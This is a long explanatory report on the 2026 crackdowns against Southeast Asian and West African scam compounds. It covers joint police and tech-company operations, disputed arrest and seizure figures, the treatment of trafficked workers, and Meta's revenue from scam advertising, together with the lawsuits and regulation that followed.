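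The order did have visible effects. Thai reporters who visited in February 2025 found many closed restaurants and hotels and several large abandoned buildings, according to The Laotian Times' *Laos Strengthens Control on Call Center Scams as Thailand Targets Fraud Rings* (2025). That September, the zone's managers and the security ministry showed foreign ambassadors around what they presented as a future modern city, according to The Star's *Golden Triangle SEZ in Laos vows safer future, new economy* (2025). The tour is weaker evidence of the order's effects than the empty buildings, because the zone's managers helped lead it.

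By 2026 police were finding scam operations elsewhere. KPL's *Lao Police Arrest 135 Suspected Online Scammers in Boten Special Economic Zone* (2026) reports that on 30 June police raided the tenth floor of an office building in the Boten zone, on the Chinese border, and arrested 135 people, including 82 Vietnamese, 22 Thai and 21 Lao nationals. A group that fits on one floor needs no walled compound, and satellite images like those that exposed the state of KK Park would not reveal it.

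### The Strike Force's measures of April 2026

On 23 April 2026, six weeks after Meta announced the results from Bangkok, the Scam Center Strike Force announced several measures against scam centres in Southeast Asia. The Treasury's sanctions on Kok An were part of the same effort. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* gives the fullest account.

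Prosecutors used evidence found at Shunda to charge two Chinese nationals, Huang Xingshan and Jiang Wen Jie, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud. They allege that Huang was a senior manager who took part in physically punishing trafficked workers, and that Jiang led a team targeting Americans. One worker under Jiang took more than $3 million from a single victim, which the organisation celebrated as a model of success. Neither man had stood trial when the department announced the charges.

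The recruitment channel, on the messaging app Telegram, had more than 6,000 followers. It advertised jobs in Cambodia for people with "American" accents who could work at night, when it is daytime in the United States. The Justice Department described the channel's seizure as the first of its kind. In the scam run by the recruiting compound, a caller posing as a bank employee told the victim that somebody had used their account to buy guns. The caller then passed the victim to a fake New York detective, and later the victim dealt with a fake court or prosecutor, until they transferred their savings. Meta, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase looked into the scammers' use of their services and names after the police alerted them.

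The 503 websites all posed as investment platforms. Agents found them through victims contacted by Operation Level Up, in which the FBI and the Secret Service look for people who are being defrauded and warn them. The operation had reached 8,935 people by March 2026, and 77 percent of them had not realised they were victims. The department estimates that the warnings saved them $563 million, or about $63,000 each. The estimate depends on a guess about how much more they would have paid, but a warning can matter a lot when victims don't know they are being defrauded. The Strike Force also seized a new version of the Tai Chang site Tickmilleas, which scammers had launched after losing the old one.

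The restrained cryptocurrency came to $701.9 million. The U.S. Department of Justice calls funds "restrained" when the holder cannot move them, either because a cryptocurrency company agreed to freeze them or because of a legal order. Restraint comes before forfeiture, so most victims would still have to wait. By 24 November the total had reached $1.08 billion, according to the department's *Scam Center Strike Force* page. Americans reported losing more than $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025.

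Although the Strike Force says that it covers Laos, none of the April measures concerned a Lao compound.

### What happened to the released workers

Many of the people who left Cambodia's compounds had no passport, money or place to stay. Thousands were on the streets of Phnom Penh in June 2026, according to Mahtani. The country's only shelter for trafficking victims open to them was full, with hundreds on the waiting list.

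They also owed the government fines for overstaying their visas. Cambodia charges foreigners $10 for each day they overstay, including days spent locked in a compound, so someone held for a year would owe about $3,650. One Ugandan whom Mahtani interviewed had come after being promised a delivery job at $850 a month. A year's fine would have equalled more than four months of that salary, which he never received. Embassies asked the government to waive the fines, but the process was slow, and in the meantime police began detaining more people for visa offences. One detainee wrote that free drinking water was available for only an hour a day.

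Whether a worker was treated as an offender or a victim depended largely on who assessed the case. Amnesty interviewed 73 survivors from 16 countries and judged that all of them met the international definition of a trafficking victim, but the Cambodian authorities had recognised none of them as victims. One survivor, Winta, was 16 when traffickers brought her from East Africa by offering her a job on a cruise ship. She said that when police found her, they threatened to send her back to the compound. The Philippines identified 13 of its citizens returning from Cambodia as trafficking victims. In the same month, South Korea flew home a group of its citizens as scam suspects.

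Reports on Myanmar were just as divided. The BBC reported the junta's claim that it had released more than 2,000 workers at KK Park, but Mehta's *Myanmar* (2025), citing state media, said the army had detained them.

Some of these workers were willing scammers, so a government cannot treat them all as victims. But Amnesty says Cambodia did not screen any of the people Amnesty interviewed. International law requires states to identify trafficking victims and not to punish them for crimes their captors forced them to commit. Screening would also help prosecutors, because former workers can identify managers, as they did in the Shunda case. This is much harder once the police have deported them.

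### Why US and Thai police depend on others

American officers, like their Thai colleagues, cannot make arrests in the three countries on their own. Tysen Duva, who heads the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that his prosecutors aimed to charge compound operators and extradite them (*Assistant Attorney General A. Tysen Duva of the Justice Department's Criminal Division*). Another country must first arrest the operators and agree to hand them over. The United States has no extradition treaty with Cambodia or Laos, and Cambodia handed Chen over to China instead.

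Police have the best chance of arresting a suspect when he travels. After losing Shunda, Huang and Jiang moved to a compound in Cambodia, where American prosecutors could not reach them. In early 2026 they decided to return to Myanmar through Thailand, where police arrested them on immigration charges. The United States then requested their extradition under its treaty with Thailand, according to BusinessWorld's *US Department of Justice takes action against scam centers in Southeast Asia*. Hu was arrested in Osaka, also outside the country where he had allegedly made his money.

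Daren Li, who pleaded guilty in California to laundering money for scammers linked to Kok An's network, removed his ankle monitor and fled the United States. The State Department now offers up to $4 million for information leading to his arrest.

CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines* reports that Thailand's armed forces bombed several Cambodian casino and hotel complexes during the border conflict between the two countries, and that Thai officials said these were scam centres that Cambodian troops were also using. The military use remains disputed. An AP photograph from April 2026 shows Thai soldiers inspecting desks in a compound at O'Smach, on the Cambodian side of the border.

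## The later joint operations, May to December 2026

After March, Meta and the police held three more joint weeks in 2026: in Washington in May, London in October, and Bangkok again from the end of November. The first two Bangkok weeks had done little online besides disabling accounts. From May, the organisers also invited companies that could freeze cryptocurrency, shut down servers or cut a compound's internet connection.

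### Washington, 18–21 May

The Scam Center Strike Force convened the May week. Investigators from the FBI, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations told the companies about specific targets in Southeast Asia. The companies combined this with their own and each other's information, then acted against users who were breaking their terms of service, according to the Justice Department's statement on the IRS website.

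The department named police from six countries, compared with eleven in March, and only Thailand's were from Asia. But it named nine companies, compared with just Meta and LINE in March. The companies that came included SpaceX (which owns Starlink), Microsoft, Google, Apple, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the network company Zenlayer, and Silent Push, a security firm that tracks the domains and servers criminals use. Together, these companies could act on most of the services that a fake investment scheme needs.

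Meta disabled more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces to Disrupt Criminal Scam*. Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, and Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency. The Justice Department put the frozen cryptocurrency at over $3.8 million, a total that probably includes the amount Coinbase froze. It also reported that companies had decommissioned servers and interrupted malicious internet traffic, but gave no numbers for either.

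The two announcements differ most on arrests. Meta reported 63, while the Justice Department reported seven, all in Thailand. Later arrests cannot explain the gap, because both figures appeared at the start of June. Nor can arrests in other countries, because Meta credited all 63 to the Royal Thai Police, as did the Thai news site Sanook in June 2026.

Meta said the operation took place in both Washington and Bangkok, and counted arrests "thus far". Its count may have included suspects whom Thai police arrested over a longer period, while the department counted only arrests it could tie to the May meetings. The department's figure of seven is the safer measure of what those meetings achieved.

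### How cutting a connection differs from disabling an account

When Meta disables an account, the worker who used it can open another. The compound's internet connection and the server hosting the fake investment site are harder to replace. The syndicate has to find a new supplier for either, and many workers may have to stop until it does.

#### Satellite terminals

A Starlink terminal is a dish that connects to the internet by satellite. Starlink can switch it off remotely, so nobody has to enter the compound, but it is difficult to identify the terminals that scammers are using. The FBI told Fox News in May 2026 that it had given location data to Starlink to help identify them, and that the company had suspended more than 7,000 terminals in Myanmar. That total may include the roughly 2,500 devices that went offline around the time of the KK Park raid.

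American prosecutors had first tried legal compulsion. In November 2025, the Strike Force was seeking warrants to seize satellite terminals at a scam centre in Myanmar, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department did not name the brand, but searchers had repeatedly found Starlink terminals in compounds near the Thai border. American officers were unlikely to be able to remove equipment from a guarded site in Myanmar, so the warrants would presumably have worked through Starlink's operator, SpaceX, an American company subject to American courts.

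By May 2026 SpaceX was cooperating voluntarily. Meta's summary of the Washington week lists "thousands of Starlink kits" among the results, but further down it says that Starlink had "continued to build on" earlier efforts, which had cut off thousands of kits. Most of the disconnections may therefore have come before that week.

A compound close to the border can get its internet connection from the Thai side even if SpaceX switches off its terminals. In the same week as the March operation, Thai police cut an illegal internet link that served a scam centre from the border town of Mae Sot. The Thai telecoms company True Corporation had noticed unusual traffic and passed on the lead, according to Chiang Rai Times' *Cyber Police Cut Illegal Internet Transmission to Scam Center* (2026).

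Disconnection can also hurt the captives. A trafficked worker who has been secretly messaging a relative or a charity loses that contact when the building goes offline.

#### Servers and IP addresses

An IP address is the number computers use to reach a particular machine or network. When a victim types in the name of a fake investment site, a public directory translates that name into the IP address of the server that stores the site.

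If police seize only a site's domain name, the server keeps running, and the scammers can register another name for a few dollars and point it at the same server. If the hosting company shuts down the server instead, every site on it goes offline at once. A server can hold dozens of sites, and some may belong to innocent customers, so the company has to check before it acts.

The scammers can recover from this too. If they kept a copy of the site, they can load it onto a new server and update the directory, perhaps within hours. But they need a hosting company that will accept them, and finding one gets harder as more companies share information about bad customers.

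These measures interrupt different parts of the fraud. Workers who lose the server can still chat with a victim, but they cannot show the fake profits or take a deposit through the site. If their compound loses its internet connection, the chat stops, but the site stays online and workers at another compound could keep using it.

### Nigeria in February and London in October

Meta was already working with British and Nigerian police before the joint weeks focused on West Africa. In February 2026, Nigerian police arrested seven suspects in Agbor, in Delta State, after Meta passed on signs of a scam centre there. The suspects allegedly posed as cryptocurrency traders and ran Facebook groups full of fake testimonials. They looked for people already using genuine investment platforms, and targeted British residents and Americans living in Britain. Police recovered 26 phones, 42 SIM cards and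 a laptop, according to Meta. The case was small, but Meta's information led to arrests at the suspected centre itself. None of the operations run from Bangkok is known to have used Meta's information to make arrests at a compound in Cambodia, Myanmar or Laos.

Britain's National Crime Agency hosted the next joint operation in London in the week of 5 October. Fifteen companies and police from ten countries took part, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026). Starks (2026) named 14 of the companies in *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*. The 14 included OpenAI, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and several firms that trace cryptocurrency, but no banks. India sent an agency, although it was not on the lists of participants published in March.

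Ghana and Nigeria also took part, so the operation included police who could enter the compounds, which the meetings on Southeast Asia had lacked. The first raids in Ghana took place in September, before the London meeting. At a compound in Sasaabi, outside Accra, police arrested 19 people and seized 303 devices. Nigerian police arrested nine more. Ghanaian police also identified 117 trafficking victims, who were waiting to return to Nigeria, and 89 scam victims who had lost an estimated $8.3 million, according to *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims ‘rescued’* (Martin, 2026).

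#### Three different arrest totals

On 8 October the FBI's director, Kash Patel, announced 130 arrests in Ghana. Addamah (2026), in *Ghana-US operation arrests 130 suspects over alleged $10 million internet fraud*, reported that his count included people whom traffickers had allegedly forced to work there. Five days later, the Justice Department announced 19 arrests and 117 rescues in Ghana, 136 people in total. The totals are so close that they probably cover much the same group. If so, officials first counted most of these workers as arrested suspects and then as rescued victims.

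Patel gave a third figure on 21 October, when he told a White House meeting that "another 300 individuals" had been arrested in Ghana and Nigeria, more than ten times the department's total of 28. He also said $15 million had been seized, according to Prokerala's *FBI chief Kash Patel says $17 bn seized as US widens war* (2026). The department had reported only that investigators identified more than $11 million in "potentially freezable" funds. Matthew Floyd, of the FBI's Criminal Investigative Division, called identifying assets "the easy part", because investigators still have to establish probable cause before they can legally seize them.

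#### Who removed the 3.7 million accounts

The Justice Department announced that the participating companies had together removed more than 3.7 million accounts, Pages and Groups linked to scam centres in West Africa. But Rob Cochrane of Meta said that his company alone had removed that many from Facebook and Instagram. WFMD's *FBI operation targets scam compounds in Africa with arrests, account takedowns* (2026) also attributes the removals to Meta.

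Both versions could be true only if the other companies removed too few accounts to change the rounded total. More likely, the department used Meta's number as the total for all the companies. Meta said most of the accounts, Pages and Groups had targeted people in the United States and Britain. Nick Sharp of the National Crime Agency said it was not yet known how many British or American victims the raided compounds had targeted, because experts were still examining the seized devices.

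### Bangkok again, December 2026

The fifth joint week ended in Bangkok in early December. The FBI, Thai police, Meta, Silent Push and other companies took part, and scam centres in Myanmar were a key target. Starks (2026), in *Coordinated scam center compound crackdown in Asia nets arrests, IP address disconnections*, reported the results that Patel had posted on social media. Police made 54 arrests in Thailand and Taiwan, the participants froze $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Meta deactivated 200,000 accounts. The partners also identified and warned a small number of new victims in the United States and Australia, a step that nobody reported in March.

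Patel added that internet disruptions had "significantly impacted" 45 scam centres. He did not define the phrase, which could cover anything from a few hours of slow internet to a lasting loss of service, so the figure should not be read as a count of closures.

Michael Sweeney of Silent Push said no officials from Myanmar were present. The FBI did not answer questions about coordination with Myanmar's government. Myanmar's absence helps explain the emphasis on connections, because companies elsewhere can shut off a server or terminal without its help.

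#### Silent Push's 46 percent

Silent Push identified 4,036 domains linked to the scam centres. It reported that active IP addresses across those domains fell by 46 percent during the Bangkok week and the weeks leading up to it. It also counted 2,874 disrupted "priority" addresses. If these made up the whole decline, the number of active addresses fell from about 6,250 to about 3,370.

Some of the decline would probably have happened without the operation, because scam sites are often short-lived and some of those live in October would have gone offline by December. To measure the operation's effect, Silent Push would need to compare its domains with similar ones that the partners had left alone.

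Silent Push was measuring its own work, and its count may also miss replacement sites. If scammers moved a known domain to a new server, its new address could still be counted as active. But if they replaced the domain, the new site would be counted only once Silent Push had found it. The 46 percent is therefore good evidence that many known sites went offline, but weak evidence of how many scam sites were online in total.

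Sweeney said the aim was a "stickier" result than usual, since scammers who are shut down tend to reappear elsewhere, and that scammers were "running out of providers to leverage". The company's figures cover too short a period to show whether either was happening.

### The five weeks side by side

| Date | Place | Partners | Accounts removed | Arrests | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 December 2025 | Bangkok | Police from five countries; Meta | 59,000, including Pages and Groups | None reported; six warrants | None reported |
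| Week of 2 March 2026 | Bangkok | Police from 11 countries; Meta and LINE | More than 150,000 | 21 | None reported |
| 18–21 May 2026 | Washington | Police from six countries; nine companies | Meta: 1.4 million, including Pages and Groups; Microsoft: 20,000 | Meta: 63; Justice Department: seven | $3.8 million frozen |
| Week of 5 October 2026 | London | Police from ten countries; 15 companies | 3.7 million, including Pages and Groups; Meta claims them all | 28 | $11 million identified, amount frozen unknown |
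| Week of 30 November 2026 | Bangkok | FBI and Thai police; Meta, Silent Push and others | 200,000 on Meta's services | 54 | $8.6 million frozen |

The figures in these rows are not directly comparable, so they do not show a trend. Unlike the March total, some of the account totals include Pages and Groups. The October arrests include people caught in raids before the London meeting. The money column mixes frozen cryptocurrency with funds that investigators had only located.

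The periods the figures cover are also uncertain. Sweeney called "disruption week" something of a misnomer, since the partners do not do all the work in one week. The account totals also suggest work over a longer period. At Meta's 2025 average of about 30,000 scam-centre accounts a day, 1.4 million removals would take almost seven weeks and 3.7 million about four months. Meta may have waited to remove networks it had been mapping for some time, or counted removals from well outside the week.

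By December, the participants had moved to another region and were concentrating on internet connections, which account totals do not measure. The drop from 3.7 million accounts in October to 200,000 in December therefore does not show that the later week achieved less.

### Operation Blackout and the $17 billion

The FBI calls its campaign against scam compounds abroad Operation Blackout. In May 2026, the bureau told Fox News that the campaign included at least four operations. Operation Zephyr Exodus was the FBI's investigation of Prince Group, and Operation Haochen concerned the Tai Chang compound. The campaign also included the takedown of Shunda.

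The fourth, Operation Sand Dollar, targeted nine compounds in Dubai that were each allegedly taking in $6 million a year. Police there made at least 276 arrests, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*, which also thanks Meta for its help. These made up almost all of the "nearly 300" arrests that Patel was then claiming for the FBI's campaign.

The FBI later counted joint weeks under the same name, Blackout. Patel described the December week as the third major Blackout operation with partners. The same arrest can therefore appear in the totals of Meta, the Justice Department and the FBI, so adding those totals could count it more than once.

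#### What the total contains

The FBI told Fox News in May that it had seized $8 billion in cryptocurrency. On 15 September, Patel told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bureau had seized $17 billion, but gave no breakdown, according to Prokerala's *FBI says it seized $17 billion in scam raids*. At the White House in October, he put the figure at "over $17 billion". In late November, after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on more than 800 defendants, Markovic (2026) put it at nearly $17 billion in *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings*. The crackdown also covered scams inside the United States, including fake jury-duty calls from prisons in Georgia.

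Most of the $17 billion is almost certainly the Prince Group bitcoin. The US Department of Justice valued the 127,271 coins at about $15 billion when it filed for their forfeiture in October 2025. The sums the Strike Force has reported seizing or restraining total less than $1.6 billion, even if none overlap. Adding the bitcoin at its 2025 value gives about $16.6 billion, close to the FBI's total.

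A fall in the price of bitcoin also explains the lower figure in May. Fox News then valued the same coins at just over $8 billion, or about $63,000 each, compared with about $118,000 each in October 2025. The later rise from $8 billion to $17 billion probably reflects either a recovery in the price or the FBI's return to the older valuation, rather than another $9 billion in seizures over the summer.

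At the White House meeting in October, President Trump said that federal law enforcement had frozen "nearly $1 billion" in cryptocurrency tied to foreign scammers. This figure is close to the Strike Force's total and evidently leaves out the Prince Group coins, so it gives a better idea of how much the US government's other operations had frozen.

#### Whether it is "money we got back"

Patel told the meeting that the $17 billion was "money we got back". The government controls the bitcoin, but it cannot pay any victims until it wins the forfeiture case, which Chen Zhi's lawyers have contested. Victims may then have to show that their losses are connected to the coins.

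The link between victims' losses and the seized funds is hard to prove. Thornburgh, a lawyer for scam victims, told ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, that his talks with Justice Department lawyers had convinced him the government was committed to denying victims' claims. In March he spent a week in Cambodia interviewing dozens of former compound workers, but found little documentation linking his clients' losses to the seized funds.

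## Scam advertising on Meta's platforms and the demand for legal duties

Some scammers pay Meta to show their advertisements, so part of its income comes from fraud, although it earns nothing directly from most of the accounts it disabled in the joint operations. In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about this income. The reports helped Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham win a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes have republished them in full.

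### How much Meta earned

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that 10.1 percent of the year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate advertisements and that Meta had later arrived at a lower number, which he would not disclose.

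Rima Amin, a Meta manager, told an advertising conference in London in early 2026 that "real scams" might have brought in 3 to 4 percent of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). Meta's revenue that year was $164.5 billion, so that range equals $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion. This is close to the $7 billion a year attributed in the documents to "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud. The main disagreement is therefore about the other $9 billion or so in the 10 percent figure. In March, David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, again called the 10 percent figure misleading but gave reporters no alternative, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

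Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion higher-risk advertisements a day. That figure counts every showing, and a single advertisement may reach a million people. Meta's removal totals count advertisements, so the two figures can't be compared to work out how much Meta missed. Meta (2026) reported that it removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone had reported them. Some people may still have seen those advertisements, or lost money to them, before Meta removed them.

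Stone also told Reuters that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. That is closer to a measure of harm, although reports would also fall if users had stopped reporting because they expected no response.

### The 95 percent threshold

Meta's automated systems estimate how likely it is that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, the company bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95 percent.

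Suppose the systems score 100 advertisers at 90 percent each, and the scores are correct. About 90 of these advertisers are fraudulent, but Meta bans none of them, because they all score below its threshold. If the threshold were 90 percent, Meta would ban all 100, including about ten honest ones.

By setting the threshold at 95 percent, Meta puts a very high value on avoiding mistaken bans, though any threshold will let some fraud through or hurt some honest businesses. If Meta could only ban or allow an advertiser, this threshold would make sense only if banning one honest advertiser did as much harm as allowing 19 fraudulent ones. But Meta could also ask all 100 advertisers to prove who they are, which would take the ten honest ones some time and probably deter many of the others.

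Meta can also remove an advertisement without banning the advertiser. Reuters reported that a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and that some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

From 2024 Meta charged higher prices to likely scammers who fell below the 95 percent threshold. Advertisers compete for space in an automated auction, and a suspected fraudster had to bid more than an honest rival to win. Stone said this was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, the policy cost Meta money overall, even though it earned more from each scam advertisement it still sold. Higher prices are probably least effective against the worst frauds, since a scammer who expects to take someone's life savings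 can outbid an ordinary shop. Stone did not address the 95 percent threshold in his published answers.

### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to reduce the company's revenue by more than 0.15 percent, or about $135 million. This limit included revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake. According to another document, Meta's income from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" was $3.5 billion over six months. Even if the team had made no mistakes, the limit would have let it block scam advertisements worth only about 4 percent of that sum.

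Stone said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams and banned goods to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, less than a third of the $3.5 billion. According to one document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent, but Stone denied that this was company policy.

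### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to foreigners. Meta sold more than $18 billion of this advertising in 2024, and calculated that about 19 percent of the money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. After what one document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent.

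Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including China. He added that automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million advertisements from Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before users saw them.

Besides closing the team, Meta had started accepting new Chinese agencies, which may also have contributed to the share rising again. Half of the advertising from the newly approved agencies broke Meta's rules. The company stopped accepting new Chinese agencies again in late 2024.

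In May 2025 Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned advertisements in a month, most of it through accounts with special protection for Meta's partners. One employee asked whether Meta would punish those partners, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

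### Paid advertisements and scam-centre accounts

The joint operations, including the one in March 2026 that disabled more than 150,000 accounts, mostly targeted scams that do not use paid advertising, which Meta calls "organic". Examples are a fake dating profile or a message from a stranger, the usual first contact in a scam run from a compound. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users encountered 22 billion organic scam attempts a day, in addition to the 15 billion advertisements.

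Scam centres use both advertising and direct messages. In 2025, Meta removed 112,000 advertising accounts that it linked to them, about 1 percent of the number of ordinary accounts it removed. This comparison understates the role of advertising, because one advertising account can reach thousands of people without anyone having to write to them. But neither Meta nor Reuters has published an estimate of how much scam advertising comes from the compounds. According to the documents, much of the Chinese share came from small and medium-sized businesses, which Meta's partner agencies had recruited.

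A fraud can also combine the two methods. In one case, Facebook and Instagram advertisements led users into WhatsApp groups, where people in China posed as American investment advisers. The FBI seized $214 million in proceeds. Removing the advertisements would have stopped them from drawing in new victims, and removing the WhatsApp accounts would have interrupted contact with people already in the groups. Prosecutors did not link this case to a compound.

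Advertising income cannot explain all of Meta's failures. In 2023 its staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of the reports. Meta earned no advertising fees from these messages. Layoffs and limits on the safety teams' use of computing power are a more likely cause. Stone said Meta had since substantially expanded its staff working on scam advertising.

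### Verifying advertisers

A customer can buy most advertisements on Meta with only an account, which requires an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta does not check. A banned advertiser can therefore return under a new name. Verification, which requires proof of identity, makes this harder. Google began to introduce it for all advertisers in 2020.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent, or about $7.9 billion at the 2024 level. Reuters reported that staff had planned to announce universal verification in 2025, but that the company's leaders changed their minds. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside other measures.

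In March 2026 Meta announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year. Their share was 55 percent in 2024 and had reached 70 percent by the announcement. Meta said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. In October Martin asked Rob Cochrane of Meta whether it would verify all advertisers, and Cochrane referred to the existing targets.

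The target is a share of revenue, so most advertisers could remain unverified if they spend little. Ten percent of Meta's 2024 revenue would be about $16 billion, as much as the disputed estimate of revenue from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta could therefore reach the target without reducing fraud much, unless it accurately judges which advertisers are low-risk.

Verified advertisers are not always honest either. Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers used stolen accounts and AI-generated documents. Horwitz tested the system by renting accounts through agencies for $30 or less each. He ran advertisements that asked people if they wanted a 10 percent weekly return, and more than 20,000 users saw them.

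### Congress and the White House

In November 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether Meta had profited from scam advertising. Meta's documents indicate that the SEC was already investigating the company over advertisements for financial scams. Martin mentioned the senators' request in October 2026 but did not report a result from either agency.

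President Trump's executive order of 6 March 2026 gives platforms no new duties. *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026) is addressed mainly to government departments. It gave them 120 days to draw up a plan against the criminal groups behind scam centres, and it threatens countries that tolerate such groups with sanctions and trade penalties. It also gave the attorney general 90 days to recommend a programme for compensating victims from seized funds. It mentions companies mainly as possible partners and sources of technical information.

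The SCAM Act would go further. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, introduced the bill in February 2026. According to Martin, it would require platforms to make a reasonable effort to check who their advertisers are and to keep out fraud. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could act against companies that failed to make that effort. The bill had not become law as of October. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

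### The lawsuits

Public authorities and consumer groups have sued Meta over scams under existing law. The US Virgin Islands filed the first such case by an attorney general in December 2025, according to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*. The Consumer Federation of America sued in Washington in April 2026, and Santa Clara County in California sued in May. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue.

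Rhode Island is seeking civil penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the advertisements and a court-appointed monitor. One of the state's examples is an advertisement that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state relies heavily on the Reuters documents but overstates one of them. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office) presents the projected 10 percent as income that Meta knew it was receiving.

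Meta's main defence in American courts is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. In June 2026 a federal judge in Baltimore relied on Section 230 to dismiss a suit over fraudulent property advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

Section 230 protects Meta less if the company helped to write the advertisement. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had clicked on advertisements that used well-known business figures to promote a penny-stock fraud. A federal judge in California rejected Meta's Section 230 argument in March 2026 because the investors had sufficiently alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). In *Suddeth*,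 the same judge sided with Meta because the plaintiffs complained only that its algorithms had spread the advertisements to more people.

In Horwitz's test, Meta's AI suggested ten new versions of his advertisement, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

These cases have not yet produced a clear victory over Meta. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Bouck* lost anyway. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that in July a California federal judge dismissed two similar class actions involving almost $30 million in losses, citing a recent ruling that federal securities law bars such claims. A case brought by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest has also got past Section 230 and reached the exchange of evidence. Goldman, a law professor,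 told American Banker that he considered the *Forrest* and *Bouck* rulings outliers (*Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*).

Plaintiffs can also sue over Meta's own promises. In another case, *Calise*, a judge let users pursue claims that Meta had broken specific promises in its terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*. The Consumer Federation similarly argues that Meta misled users about its work against scams.

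Meta replies in its *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that it never claimed its checks were perfect and that its terms do not guarantee safety. It also argues that Section 230 covers the claim and that users agreed to bring disputes only in California. The Federation opposed dismissal in July. No court appears to have decided whether Meta is liable in any of the four suits by public authorities and the Federation.

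### Duties in other countries

Some governments already require platforms to act against scam advertising, and Taiwan provides the most evidence of the results. In 2024 its regulators told Meta to verify every advertiser or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam advertisements had since fallen by 96 percent. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by at most 29 percent. The ministry's figure covers a longer period and reflects other measures too, including an AI system that scans Meta's advertisements, so verification alone probably did not cause the whole fall.

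**Singapore** also requires verification. In December 2025 its home affairs ministry said it would broaden the checks and had asked Meta for a formal explanation of the scams still on its platforms. The ministry promised enforcement action if it found Meta had broken the law.

Thailand hosted the Bangkok operations and works with Meta as a police partner, but it also regulates the company. In April 2025 it amended its emergency decree on technology crime to make social media companies share liability for victims' losses with banks and phone companies if they fail to meet official standards.

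Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. The law allows fines of more than A$50 million for banks, phone companies and digital platforms that do not take reasonable steps against scams. The duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 includes duties on fraudulent advertising, but they depend on codes of practice from the regulator Ofcom. Cavaglieri reported in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* that the consumer group Which? was still calling for these codes in November 2025. A government fraud strategy in March 2026 proposed shifting more responsibility to technology companies, although The Record reported criticism that it introduced no substantial obligations.

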